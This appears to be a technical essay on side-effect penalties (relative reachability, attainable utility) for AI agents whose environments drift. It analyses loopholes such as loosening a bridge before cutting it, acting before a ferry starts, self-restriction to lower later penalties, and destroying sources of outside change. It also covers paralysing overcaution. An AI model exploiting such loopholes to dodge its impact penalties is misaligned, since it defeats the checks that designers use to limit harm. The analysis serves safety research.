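When the dynamics change, the same act can incur a larger penalty at one time than at another, and an agent that can choose when to act will take advantage of this. For example, suppose a robot has to cut down an old rope bridge to lay a cable. The bridge is the only way to some target and allows one attempt at crossing, with a chance of success that falls by 10% each step. The stepwise penalty for cutting it is proportional to the remaining reachability, so the penalty at step 10 is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, times the penalty at step 0.

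Suppose the penalty for cutting the bridge is 5 at step 0, the cable is worth a reward of 3, and reward is discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. At first, the robot refuses to cut the bridge. The penalty falls below 3 at step 5, but the robot does best by waiting until step 28, when the penalty has dropped to 0.26.

This smaller penalty is correct, even though it looks like a loophole, because the robot removes less by cutting the bridge at step 28. By then the bridge is nearly useless, and people have had 28 more steps to cross it. A penalty of 5 at that point would punish the robot for the ageing of the ropes, which it did not cause. If the cable is urgent, the task reward should reflect that.

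The reduced penalty is wrong if the agent caused the decay. Suppose the bridge was sound and the robot loosens the ropes at step 0. Reachability drops from 1 to 0.9, so the robot gets a penalty of 0.1. By step 10 reachability has decayed to 0.35, and cutting the bridge down then adds a penalty of 0.35. The total penalty for destroying a sound bridge is 0.45 instead of 1. Inaction rollouts mostly close this loophole. At a rollout discount of 0.99, the penalty is 0.92 for loosening the ropes and another 0.03 for cutting the bridge down later.

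But rollouts have an unwelcome effect on options that are short-lived anyway. For the bridge that was already decaying, the rollout averages reachability over a long future in which the bridge would mostly have been useless. Cutting it at step 0 then costs only

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,0.9^k = \frac{0.01}{1-0.891} \approx 0.09$$

of the full price. The same would apply to a meal that will spoil in a few days, which may be the very thing somebody needs this evening. One way round this is to compute the loss for each target twice, with and without the rollout, and charge the larger amount. The no-op still costs nothing, and the price of cutting the decaying bridge at step 0 returns to 1. This does not help with the short river visit, where the larger figure is the one that paralyses the robot.

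Frozen reachability creates a different timing incentive, which is a mistake. Suppose a ferry to an island starts running in seven days, and the robot is considering whether to dismantle the landing stage. Under today's dynamics nobody can reach the island, with or without a landing stage, so dismantling it today incurs no penalty. Once the ferry runs, dismantling it would incur the full penalty for every target on the island. The robot therefore has a reason to dismantle the stage before the ferry starts. With forward-looking reachability and $\gamma_r = 0.99$, dismantling it today incurs $0.99^7$, or about 0.93, of the full penalty, so the reason to hurry almost disappears.

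### Paying to have fewer choices

An agent can also change its later penalties by changing what it is able to do. In another comment on Vika's post, Armstrong says that the stepwise inaction penalty is time-inconsistent, meaning that the agent would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices. In his example, a robot on a grid gets a reward for stepping on a blue button, and the only auxiliary goal is to step on a red one. The robot isn't rewarded for pressing the red button, but its route to the blue button passes near the red one. This changes how soon the robot could press the red button, and AUP penalises that change.

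A simplified version with numbers shows how a robot can lower its penalty by restricting itself. Suppose a red button $n$ steps away is worth $0.9^n$. The robot starts 7 steps from the button, passes within 3 steps of it, and finishes 7 steps away again, after 8 steps in total. Approaching raises the auxiliary value from 0.48 to 0.73 and leaving lowers it again, so the penalties add up to 0.50. Now suppose the robot first disables the move that presses the red button for the next 20 steps. The button's value immediately falls to $0.9^{20}$, or 0.12, for a single penalty of 0.36. After that, the robot could not press the button before step 20 wherever it stood, so walking past adds no penalty. The restriction therefore lowers the total penalty by 0.14, even though the robot was never going to press the button.

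If only losses count, the penalty is 0.25 for the walk and still 0.36 for the restriction, so the restriction does not lower the total penalty on this route. It would on a route that approached the button and left it twice. Armstrong shows that the starting-state and initial inaction baselines create the same kind of incentive.

The follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, attributes the problem to how these penalties measure ability, not to resetting the baseline at each step. AUP measures how well the agent could do if it chose its actions optimally, so the penalty depends on which actions the agent has. A penalty that depended only on the state of the world would be an ordinary reward function, and an agent with such a reward gains nothing by restricting its own actions. However, "the robot cannot go south" can be written as a missing action or as a state in which going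 south has no effect. In the second form the agent counts as time-consistent, but it still puts itself in that state and behaves the same way.

A reader's reply to the post raises two objections. First, the example relies on a free action outside the model, such as a robot breaking its own legs when the model contains no such action. That would be a fault in the model, separate from any fault in the penalty. Second, the outcome depends on what computes the penalty. An evaluator outside the agent can keep calculating as though the agent had all its original actions, in which case the restriction does not reduce the penalty. The reader also warns that if the outside evaluator does account for the agent's restrictions, the agent could announce that it will always follow the policy with the lowest penalty. An evaluator that accepted this announcement would leave every high-penalty action out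 of the calculation.

Calculating with the original actions is a good fix while the robot's body and permissions stay the same, but drift complicates it. If wear disables the robot's arm, a calculation that still includes the arm will penalise the robot for locking a cupboard it could no longer have opened. If the designer updates the list of actions whenever an ability disappears, the robot can lower its later penalties by breaking the arm itself. The list should therefore change when the environment removes an ability but not when the robot gives one up. If a joint wears out, an engineer may have to find out whether the robot had been overloading it.

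## Estimating reachability and the baseline from experience

The calculations so far assume that the designer knows the reachabilities or can forecast them. An agent without such a model has to estimate them from its own attempts. The published learning rules for RR and AUP come from environments with fixed dynamics, where an old observation is as good as a new one. When the dynamics drift, an estimate that was right when the agent formed it can become wrong, or stale. By the error bound derived earlier, staleness matters only when it affects the two branches differently, as happens when a way back has closed.

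### A table that only gains routes

The RR agents of Krakovna and colleagues keep a table of $R(x;y)$ for every pair of states. Each entry starts at 1 if the two states are the same and 0 otherwise, so different states initially count as unreachable from each other. When the agent moves from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, it updates $R(x;y)$ for every state $x$ that can reach $s_t$ and every state $y$ that $s_{t+1}$ can reach, if the new transition creates a shorter path from $x$ to $y$. The paper describes no step that lowers an entry or removes a route.

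Suppose a robot has crossed a bridge and come back, so its reachability table contains both directions. The way back then closes. The next time the robot crosses and tries to go home, it stays on the far bank. The only new transition is from the far bank to itself, which doesn't shorten any path, so the table still lists home as one step away. Even if people repeatedly bring the robot home, the penalty for its next crossing will still be close to zero.

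Gradual decay causes the same error. The update assumes a deterministic environment, so it treats a single success as proof that a route always works. For the failing bridge that lets the robot across once in a hundred attempts, the true discounted reachability is about 0.50, but the table would still give 0.99.

The rule for attainable utility in the same paper has this defect too. For each pair of states where the agent has seen a one-step move from $x$ to $y$, it sets

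$$V_r(x) \leftarrow \max\big(V_r(x),\; u(x) + \gamma_r V_r(y)\big),$$

where $u(x)$ is the auxiliary reward in $x$. The maximum keeps the old value whenever the new one is lower.

Dropping the maximum is the obvious repair, but it can be very slow. After the bridge has closed, two neighbouring squares on the far bank each get their value for getting home from the other, multiplied by the discount. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the values shrink by about 1% per round of updates and need about 230 rounds to fall below 0.1, and with no discount they never fall. It is safer to store the observed transitions with their dates, delete a transition once it stops working, and rebuild the table from its starting values. This is feasible in a gridworld, but with 1,000 states the table already has a million entries, and Krakovna and colleagues say that exact RR is not tractable in anything more complex than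 a gridworld.

### How slowly Q-learning forgets

AUP learns its auxiliary values by Q-learning. After taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$, the agent of Turner and colleagues updates each auxiliary value by

$$Q_{R_i}(s,a) \leftarrow Q_{R_i}(s,a) + \alpha\Big(R_i(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{R_i}(s',a') - Q_{R_i}(s,a)\Big).$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each new experience moves the estimate, up or down. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for returning to the home bank, the estimate is 1, and the bridge has closed. If a failed attempt to return ends the episode, each failure multiplies the estimate by $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate is still 0.35 after a deployed robot has been stranded across the river 10 times, and it falls below 0.1 only after 22 times.

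The estimate falls much more slowly if the robot can try again after a failure. The update then values the failed attempt at $\gamma$ times the value of the best action from the same spot, which is the same stale estimate, so each attempt multiplies the estimate by $1 - \alpha(1-\gamma)$. At Turner's default discount of 0.996 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate needs about 5,800 attempts to fall below 0.1. These figures follow from the update rule, and no experiment has measured them. Even then, the robot has only learned the value of being on the far bank. The value of crossing from the home side is a separate entry, which the robot updates only by crossing again.

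Turner and colleagues used a default step size of 1, which replaces the old estimate completely. This cuts the 22 attempts to one and the 5,800 to about 575, but it makes estimates noisy wherever outcomes are random. For a route that works half the time, an agent with $\alpha = 1$ switches between estimates of 0 and 1, depending on its last attempt. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate stays around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

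AUP's convergence proof assumes fixed dynamics, so it does not apply when the dynamics drift. The usual convergence results for Q-learning also require the step size to shrink towards zero so that the noise averages out, but tracking drift requires a step size that does not shrink to zero. If the step size is one over the number of visits, the estimate is a plain average, and after 1,000 successful crossings it would take 9,000 failures to bring it down to 0.1.

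Giving the agent an up-to-date model solves only part of the problem. Turner's planning agents took their auxiliary values from the model-free learner. If the bridge closed, such a planner could correctly predict that it would end up on the far bank but still use the value learned for that position before the closure.

Larger worlds need a neural network instead of a table. In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues train a network to estimate the discounted reachability of a goal state from a starting state. This approximation reduces accuracy even when the rules are fixed. In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, the agent using the exact method caused no side effects, the agent using the network averaged 0.53 per episode, and an agent with no auxiliary reward caused 2. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory.

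The network can lower its estimates, but it trains only on goals sampled from a set of 100 stored states. When the agent encounters a state outside this set, that state replaces a random stored one with probability 0.01, so each stored state has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being replaced at each such encounter. After a route closes, the agent no longer encounters the states beyond it, and they gradually drop out of the set. If the route reopens much later, the network's estimates for those states will reflect whatever it has since learned about other goals.

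### Why agents find closures and miss reopenings

An agent discovers that a route has closed by getting stuck, which sets it back but does give it evidence of the change. It gets no evidence that a route has reopened unless somebody tries it, and the penalty discourages the agent from trying.

In the example of the one-way door, crossing had a penalty of 5 and the errand was worth 3. After the locksmith's visit, the robot could find out that the door now opens both ways only by going through it or by looking from the other side. It does neither, because it still estimates the penalty at 5, which is more than the errand is worth. More experience does not correct this estimate, because none of the robot's experience involves the door.

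RR's starting values create another obstacle when a new place opens up. Suppose the robot knows nine places that are all reachable from each other, and a ferry to a tenth starts running. When the robot first lands there, the table contains no route from the tenth place to any other. The baseline state can reach the other nine, so RR is 0.9, and with $\beta = 10$ the penalty is 9. One trip home fills in the missing entries, and the next landing would have no penalty. But the robot's estimate of the reward for taking the ferry still includes the penalty of 9, and the robot revises that estimate only by taking the ferry again.

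During training, random exploration gives an agent the experience it needs to estimate reachability. Krakovna's agents explored for the first 90% of their episodes. Turner's learner explored at random for 4,000 episodes, then took a random action about one time in five for another 2,000. After that, the agents followed their best estimates, which is reasonable if the environment's dynamics no longer change. If a new route opens after an agent stops exploring, the agent will probably never find it. But an agent that keeps exploring at random will sometimes cause the side effects the penalty is meant to prevent, such as breaking a vase.

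The two errors therefore last for different lengths of time. If the agent still treats a closed route as open, the penalty is too weak until the agent has been stranded often enough to correct its estimate. Treating an open route as closed can stop the agent from acting indefinitely, and nobody may notice, because declining an errand does no damage.

### Errors in the baseline model

An inaction baseline also requires an estimate of what would happen if the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model for this in their first paper and left learning a model to later work. If the model is wrong, the penalty counts changes the agent did not cause or omits changes that it did.

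Suppose an option's reachability decays by 10% a step on its own, but the baseline model predicts 5%. Under the initial inaction baseline, the predicted reachability after 10 steps is $0.95^{10}$, about 0.60, but the true value is $0.9^{10}$, about 0.35. An agent that has done nothing incurs a penalty of 0.25 for this option, which it can avoid by interfering to keep the option reachable.

With the opposite error, the option decays by 5% a step but the model predicts 10%. After 10 steps the option is worth 0.60, but the baseline is 0.35. If the agent destroys the option, the penalty is 0.35 instead of 0.60. The agent could also reduce the option's value by 0.25 without any penalty, because the value would still match the baseline.

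The stepwise baseline limits the first kind of error because it restarts from the real state at every step, so each prediction is off by only 5% of what remains. Over 10 steps, the false penalties add up to about 0.33, compared with about 1.76 under initial inaction, which repeats the whole accumulated error each time. This gives a designer who doubts the baseline model a reason to prefer the stepwise version, to weigh against its failure with exposure.

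In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues learn the baseline from experience. Their agent samples from the outcomes it has seen after taking the no-op, and it assumes the state stays the same if it has never tried the no-op there. On their test worlds, this gave results similar to those with an exact model. But those worlds had fixed rules, and the agents trained for tens of thousands of episodes, so they had plenty of time to try the no-op in most states that mattered.

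Drift undermines both halves of this method. If the agent has seen 90 no-ops at a riverbank before the bank began to erode and 10 since, its estimate mostly reflects the river before the erosion. The assumption that nothing changes is also least safe where the agent needs it most, since drift tends to lead into states the agent has never seen. When the river first floods, the agent has no record of what happens there if it does nothing. In the baseline, the water therefore stays still, and the method penalizes the agent for everything that washes away.

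Model-free AUP needs no separate model of inaction because it learns $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$ like any other value. But an agent working on its task rarely takes the no-op, so this value is rarely updated. Suppose drift lowers the value of the only auxiliary goal from 10 to 6 whatever the agent does. The estimate for the agent's usual action soon falls to 6, while the estimate for the no-op is still 10. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the agent incurs a penalty of about 0.27 for an action with no effect. If the penalty is large enough to make the agent take the no-op instead, the no-op's estimate is updated and the error can correct itself. If the task reward outweighs the penalty, the agent keeps acting and the false penalty continues.

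An agent penalized for outside changes may also try to destroy their source. SafeLife is a set of test worlds for side effects, some of which contain random generators that keep producing new patterns. According to its description on Weights & Biases, an agent penalized for any change might destroy the generators to stop new patterns from appearing. A poor baseline model could create the same incentive for RR or AUP, because the penalty would count changes the model fails to predict as the agent's effects.

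The designer can check the baseline model whenever the agent stands idle by comparing the state the model predicted with the one that followed. The true penalty for a no-op is zero, so any nonzero penalty comes from an error in the model or a random event. Repeated nonzero penalties suggest that the model is wrong. For AUP, the check has to compare auxiliary values before and after the idle step, because the formula subtracts the no-op's value from itself and so always gives zero for a no-op.

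### Learning irreversibility from the order of events

An agent can also infer irreversibility from the order of its observations, without a table of routes or a baseline. If it often sees whole vases turn into broken ones and never sees the reverse, that suggests that breaking a vase is irreversible.

Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, train a neural network to give each state a number $h(s)$ that rises over time. Training maximises the average increase $h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)$ along recorded sequences of states, with a second term that keeps the numbers from growing without limit. Moves that the agent makes equally often in both directions cancel out, so $h$ stays level along them and rises along moves that happen in only one direction. The rise $\eta = h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)$ measures how irreversible a step was, and the reward becomes $r_t - \beta\max(\eta,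 0)$.

The test world was a grid of 7 by 7 squares, about half of which held a vase that disappeared when the agent walked into it. The network was trained on 4,096 random walks of 128 steps each. Its output stayed flat while the agent moved around and jumped by roughly the same amount each time a vase broke, so it roughly tracked the number of broken vases. A second agent, penalized based on these jumps, broke fewer vases but reached its goal less often. The experiment did not ensure that every goal could be reached without breaking a vase.

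Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, train a network on a simpler task, which is to put two randomly chosen events from the same run in chronological order. If one event always comes first, an irreversible step probably lies between them. *Learning to Undo* (2025) reuses this estimator, adds a way of rolling actions back, and writes the quantity as

$$\psi(y, x) = \frac{\text{expected number of pairs with } y \text{ after } x}{\text{expected number of pairs with } y \text{ before or after } x},$$

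counting only pairs that lie within a fixed number of steps of each other. A value near 0.5 means that the states occur in either order, and a value near 1 means that $y$ always comes later. The score of an action in state $s$ is the average of $\psi(s', s)$ over the states $s'$ that it may lead to.

Both methods depend on who produced the data. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of a practitioner of kintsugi, the Japanese art of mending broken pottery. In recordings of this person's work, broken vases come first and whole ones later, so the network would learn that mending is irreversible and breaking is not. To avoid this, the researchers collect data with a random policy, which is not skilled enough to mend anything. However, a random policy has to break many vases. This is acceptable in a simulator, but after a change in the real world, the designer would have to run the random policy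 there again.

They also warn that two states can get the same $h$ because no path connects them. A place that has been cut off may therefore look perfectly reversible, because the network's training data contain no transitions, one-way or otherwise, between it and the other states.

Old data slow these methods down just as they slow Q-learning. Suppose the record contains 1,000 pairs, half in each order, from when a door worked both ways. If the door then becomes one-way, $\psi$ rises above 0.9 only after more than 4,000 new pairs, all in the same order, are added.

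### What nightfall does to these methods

Order-based methods have no baseline, so they cannot separate the agent's effects from changes that would have happened anyway. For example, daylight only fades as evening approaches, whatever a robot does. If the robot's observations include the daylight, these methods cannot distinguish this fading from an effect of the robot's actions.

A robot that walks across a room and back never returns to its earlier state, because the room is darker than before. Darker states always come after brighter ones, so the ordering method gives $\psi = 1$ for walking, for breaking a vase and for standing still. A network with brightness in its input can order any two states by brightness alone, without learning anything about vases. Subtracting the no-op's score doesn't help, because that score is also 1 and every action then has a penalty of zero.

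Window length matters when the drift is cyclical. If dusk comes six hours after noon, it comes eighteen hours before the next noon. A window shorter than eighteen hours can only contain noon followed by dusk, so the estimator classifies the change as irreversible. With a 24-hour window, both orders appear equally often and $\psi$ is 0.5.

Rahaman and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the nightfall case. They added a clock to the state, in the form of an image whose pixels all brightened steadily with the time step. This raised the score $\eta$ by a constant for every transition. The jumps for broken vases mostly remained visible, but the researchers concluded that the model might be susceptible to misleading signals of this sort. When they replaced the clock with random noise, the background became noisier and the jumps stayed clear. Steady drift therefore makes this method score every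 action as somewhat irreversible, but the scores can still distinguish breaking a vase from taking a step.

A constant addition can still change the agent's behavior. Suppose breaking a vase adds 1 to the score and the clock adds 0.2 per step. A detour six steps longer than the direct route adds an extra 1.2, so the agent breaks the vase instead. The penalty experiment ignored all scores below a fixed threshold, which would remove the constant as long as it stayed below that threshold. If the drift sped up and pushed every step over the threshold, the agent would incur the same penalty for each step whether it walked, broke something or stood still, and it would do best to finish as fast as possible.

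In another of their experiments, an agent waters tomato plants that lose 2% of their moisture per step. Drying is a steady outside change like nightfall, and the agent's reward uses $\eta$ minus its own running average, which removes the steady part. The running average $m_t$ keeps 95% of its old value at each step and takes 5% from the new score. This worked as a reward for watering. As an impact penalty it would have a loophole, because $\eta_t - m_t = 20\,(m_{t+1} - m_t)$ and the sum over a run is therefore

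$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (\eta_t - m_t) = 20\,(m_T - m_0).$$

An agent could break every vase in the building and then do nothing until the average fell back to its starting value. The negative penalties it received while waiting would cancel the whole penalty for breaking the vases. Ignoring negative values prevents this, but an agent that breaks one vase per step would still be penalized for at most 20 of them.

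It is better to subtract the score that the no-op would have received from the same state. The fading light then adds the same amount to both scores, so its effect cancels. But this brings back the stepwise baseline and the need to predict what happens when the agent does nothing, which Rahaman and colleagues had hoped to avoid. The other option is to hide the light from the network. This also works for the ordering method, provided the designer can find and remove everything that changes by itself, which outdoors would include the shadows.

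### Forgetting, change detection and safe trials

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* describes the general problem as deciding which past evidence still holds. The survey covers agents that adapt through a record of their experience rather than further training, but its central point applies to any learner: old data can become stale or misleading after a change, and useful again when earlier conditions return. An agent that learns to cross a tidal causeway but discards its old data at each high tide has to relearn the crossing twice a day. It can avoid this by keeping one table of routes for each regime and switching between them. The survey lists better ways of choosing and forgetting old evidence among the open problems.

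A change in the environment usually invalidates only part of the agent's record. If a bridge washes out, the agent should discard the transitions that used it and keep the rest, such as those between corridors in a building ten miles away. This is another reason to store individual transitions, since an entry for a long journey does not show which transitions it depends on.

Q-learning forgets only when the agent revisits a state, so the designer needs a separate rule for routes that nobody has tried lately. Suppose an open route closes with probability $c$ per step and a closed one reopens with probability $o$. If the agent last saw the route closed $n$ steps ago, the chance that it is open now is

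$$\frac{o}{c+o}\Big(1 - (1-c-o)^n\Big).$$

In the door example, if the robot gets only one attempt to return, the expected penalty is 5 times the chance that the door is still shut, so the robot accepts the errand worth 3 once the chance that the door is open exceeds 0.4. With $c = o = 0.05$, the robot tries again after 16 steps without being told to. With $o = 0.01$, the chance never rises above about 0.17, so the robot never goes.

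If all old estimates faded towards zero, the penalty for destroying things the robot has not visited recently would be too small. For example, if the robot has not visited an archive for a year and its estimate of the archive's reachability has faded to 0.2 in both branches, the penalty for destroying the archive is 0.2 instead of 1. The formula avoids this if closures are rare compared with reopenings, because the chance that an open route is still open then stays high.

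Change detection reacts faster than averaging when the agent uses a route. Suppose a crossing normally works nine times out of ten, and the agent assigns a 1% chance that it has closed since its last success. The probability of a closure is about 9% after one failure, 50% after two, and 91% after three. After those three failures, an average with step size 0.1 would still put the crossing's success rate at 0.66. If the route had never failed before, a single failure is enough to indicate a closure. The survey cites several methods of this kind, including some that restart learning after a detected change. None detects a change on a route that the agent avoids.

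That leaves deliberate trials. The easiest ones don't put the robot at risk, such as trying the inside handle while holding the door open, or asking somebody who lives on the far bank. For riskier trials, the designer can arrange a rescue. If a person can fetch a stranded robot within 30 steps, home has a reachability of at least $0.99^{30}$, about 0.74, from the far bank. The penalty for crossing is then at most about 1.3 instead of 5, so the robot makes the trip for a reward of 3. Nobody has to relax the penalty, because the formula already counts the rescuer as part of the environment.

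*When to Ask for Help* (2022) offers a way to limit how often an agent needs rescuing. Its method, PAINT, trains a classifier to recognise states from which the agent cannot recover, and uses it to decide when to ask for an intervention. The classifier can become inaccurate when the environment's dynamics change, so the designer would do well to schedule some trials even when the classifier is confident.

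An agent that plans far enough ahead may decide to run unsupervised trials. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the door has reopened, and the robot expects $N$ errands worth 3 each on the other side. If the door has reopened, it earns $3N$. If not, it loses 2 on the first errand and is stuck. The expected reward from trying is positive when $0.1 \times 3N$ exceeds $0.9 \times 2$, that is, when there are more than six errands. Trying would then be the right choice by the robot's own reward, but the people who rely on the robot would have a 90% chance of losing it, so they may prefer to send somebody to look at the door.

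## Setting the strength of the penalty

Even when the agent has a good estimate of what an action closes off, the designer must decide how heavily to penalize that loss. Designers usually fix this weight, written $\beta$ for RR and $\lambda$ for AUP, before deployment. Drift can make a fixed weight too high or too low even if every estimate is correct, because it changes the size of the penalties that the weight multiplies. How much it changes them depends on what the designer divides the penalty by.

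### Dividing by every option or by those that remain

AUP divides its penalty by a scale, the total the agent could still achieve after a no-op. RR divides by the number of states, which stays the same even if the routes between them change. If an agent has three options, each worth 1, and an action halves one of them, both AUP and RR give a penalty of $0.5/3$, or 0.167. The table shows how the penalty for the same action changes after two kinds of drift.

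| Situation | Options before the action | AUP with its scale | RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 1, 1, 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Drift halves every option | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Drift closes the other two options | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.167 |

RR can become too weak, because once drift has halved every option, an agent that damages a road receives half the penalty it would have received before, at a time when people have little to spare. AUP can become so strong that it prevents useful work. Once two of three roads have closed, any work that disturbs the third incurs three times the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the penalty rises from 0.11 to 0.33, so the agent gives up a repair worth 0.2 that it would have made before the closures.

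Whether AUP is wrong in the last row depends on whether the options can replace one another, which neither formula takes into account. If all three roads lead to the same hospital, damaging the last usable one is worse than damaging one of three, so AUP's higher penalty is right. If they lead to three separate villages, the third village loses the same amount whatever has happened to the others, so RR's figure is better.

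New options have the opposite effect on AUP. If three more become available, each worth 1, AUP's penalty for the same action falls to 0.083. An agent in a growing company could therefore receive a smaller and smaller penalty for deleting an archive as the company adds unrelated systems. RR avoids this only if the designer listed the new places among the states from the start.

The scale does give AUP's weight a stable meaning. *Conservative Agency* found that with $\lambda$ above 1 the agent never ended an episode by reaching the goal, even though the auxiliary goals were random and the gridworlds differed. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equals the scale and the agent's net reward is $1 - \lambda$. The weight is therefore the penalty for giving up everything the agent could still do, under any dynamics. RR's weight is instead the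 penalty for losing every state on the list, so in the last row of the table, an RR agent that destroys the only remaining option receives a penalty of just a third of $\beta$.

Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to divide by the penalty for some mild action, such as taking one step. Adding a constant to an auxiliary reward then has no effect on the scaled penalty, whereas with the usual scale it can have a large one. For example, with the usual scale and a discount of 0.996, adding 1 to each auxiliary reward adds 250 to each option's value, and the 0.167 in the first row shrinks to about 0.0007. But dividing by a mild action's penalty can fail when the dynamics drift. If the action affects only an option that has since closed, its penalty is zero and the formula divides by zero.

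Later versions of AUP leave out the scale. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) divides by the number of auxiliary rewards instead, so its penalty responds to drift as RR does in the table. Overman and Bayati use the plain sum because they adjust the weight anyway. A reviewer who reads that an agent "uses AUP" therefore has to check the formula before predicting the effect of drift.

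### Where the published weights came from

Krakovna and colleagues ran a grid search over eight weights and measured performance with a function hidden from the agent. This function represented the designer's true preferences, including whether the vase broke or the customer got the sushi. The method is a fair way to compare penalties at their best, but it doesn't help a designer in the field, who uses an impact penalty because nobody could write that function down. Nor can that designer rerun 10,000 episodes each time the dynamics change, such as when a bridge closes.

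Turner and colleagues suggest a procedure that needs less information, in which the designer starts with a high weight and lowers it until the agent does its task. If they stop at the first weight that works, the agent is more likely to be too cautious than too careless. In the paper's Options gridworld, where the agent can push a crate into a corner, small weights brought side effects back.

Lindner and colleagues object that lowering the weight $\beta$ in fixed steps can take an agent straight from idle to unsafe, because the useful range may be narrow. Suppose a robot can do a job carefully, for a reward of 1 and an unweighted penalty of 0.2, or take a faster shortcut, for a reward of 1.1 and an unweighted penalty of 0.25. It prefers the careful way to the shortcut if $0.05\beta$ exceeds 0.1, so $\beta$ must be above 2. It prefers the careful way to doing nothing if $0.2\beta$ is below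 1, so $\beta$ must be below 5. If a designer starts at 11 and goes down in steps of 5, the robot stays idle at 11 and 6, then takes the shortcut at 1.

Drift in the dynamics shifts this range. If it halves both penalties, the useful weights lie between 4 and 10, and a robot with a weight of 3 starts taking the shortcut. If it doubles them, the range is 1 to 2.5, and the same robot stops doing its task. If the penalties grow or shrink by a factor of more than 2.5, no single weight works for both the old and new dynamics.

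The same thing can happen to an act that the agent should refuse. If the act brings a reward of 1 and has a penalty of 0.5, a weight of 3 makes the weighted penalty 1.5, so the agent doesn't act. If drift lowers the penalty to 0.1, the weighted penalty falls to 0.3 and the agent goes ahead. This is correct if the act now does less damage, as with the rope bridge that had almost rotted away, but it is a failure if the harm is unchanged and only the measured penalty has shrunk, for example because the auxiliary goals no longer depend on the thing the agent destroys. The weight would then have to be at least 10 to stop the agent.

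Naiff and Goel call choosing a satisfactory trade-off between value and impact an open problem, even for a designer who has the correct measure of impact. They suggest that an agent should perhaps avoid any action off the "efficient frontier", where some alternative offers as much value with less impact. Any positive weight on the penalty already guarantees this, since the alternative always scores higher. The weight therefore determines only which action on the frontier the agent chooses. Drift that multiplies every penalty by the same factor doesn't change which actions are on the frontier, but it changes which one the agent chooses at a fixed weight.

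How the weight should respond to drift depends partly on how it is interpreted. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret the weight, $\lambda$, as the designer's doubt about whether the task reward is right. Since the designer wrote that reward for the old dynamics, a change in the dynamics would be a reason to raise the weight for a while. Lindner and colleagues point out that the weight can also stand for a constraint, such as a limit on total impact. A weight that makes the best penalised solution satisfy such a limit is called a Lagrange multiplier, and its value depends on the dynamics. A designer who cares about the limit should therefore keep the limit fixed and let the weight change.

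### One set of settings on four tasks

No published experiment tunes a penalty weight, changes the dynamics and measures the effect on RR or on AUP with its original scale. The SafeLife results in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* provide only indirect evidence. SafeLife's worlds follow Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward by building or removing patterns, and the experimenters measure how much it disturbs green patterns that the reward ignores. They tuned their settings on one easy building task and used them on three other tasks.

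| Task | Side effects compared with an agent without a penalty | Reward compared with that agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy building task (used for tuning) | 28% | higher |
| Building among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Building near random generators of new cells | 39% | 11% higher |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | similar |

The penalty removed almost three quarters of the side effects on the task used for tuning, but only about a quarter on the removal task. The weight may not explain these differences, because the experimenters also reused the other settings and damage is easier to avoid in some tasks than in others. The experiments also did not test a change of rules during a run. The results do show that a setting's success in one environment is a poor predictor of how much protection it will give in another.

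In a second experiment, Turner and colleagues varied the penalty weight on the easy task. The agent became more conservative when they raised the weight from the default of 0.1 to 0.5, and it stopped moving at higher values. They also raised the weight gradually during training, from 0.001 to its final value, because an agent that faces the full penalty before it has learned the task may choose inaction. The same problem could arise after drift, when an agent that has to relearn its task under new dynamics would face the full penalty from the start unless the designer lowers the weight and accepts more side effects while it learns.

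### Adjusting the weight after each loss

Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), the method that Overman and Bayati published in May 2026, replaces the fixed weight with a target for how often harm may occur. At each step the agent has a set of candidate actions $a$, each with a utility $U(s,a)$. A group of overseers scores them, and the penalty $\Delta(s,a)$ is the total difference between their scores for $a$ and their scores for a baseline action. The agent takes the action with the highest

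$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a),$$

and takes the baseline action if there is a tie. It then observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 (no harm) and 1, and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target for the average loss and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a harmful step (a loss of 1) raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless step (a loss of 0) lowers it by 0.005. Because 19 harmless steps cancel one harmful step, the weight stays level when 5% of steps are harmful, which is the target.

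The guarantee comes from adding up these updates. After $n$ steps, the average loss is

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda_n - \lambda_0}{\eta n},$$

so it can stay above the target only if the weight keeps rising. But there is a threshold $\bar\lambda$ above which the penalty outweighs any gain in utility and the agent always takes the baseline action. If that action is harmless, the weight falls whenever it is above $\bar\lambda$, and so it never exceeds $\bar\lambda + \eta$. This gives

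$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}.$$

With $\bar\lambda = 2$ and a starting weight of zero, the bound is 26% after 100 steps, 7.1% after 1,000 and 5.2% after 10,000. Starting the weight at the threshold lowers the 100-step bound to 6%, but the agent may do nothing at first, and the weight then takes 400 harmless steps to fall to zero.

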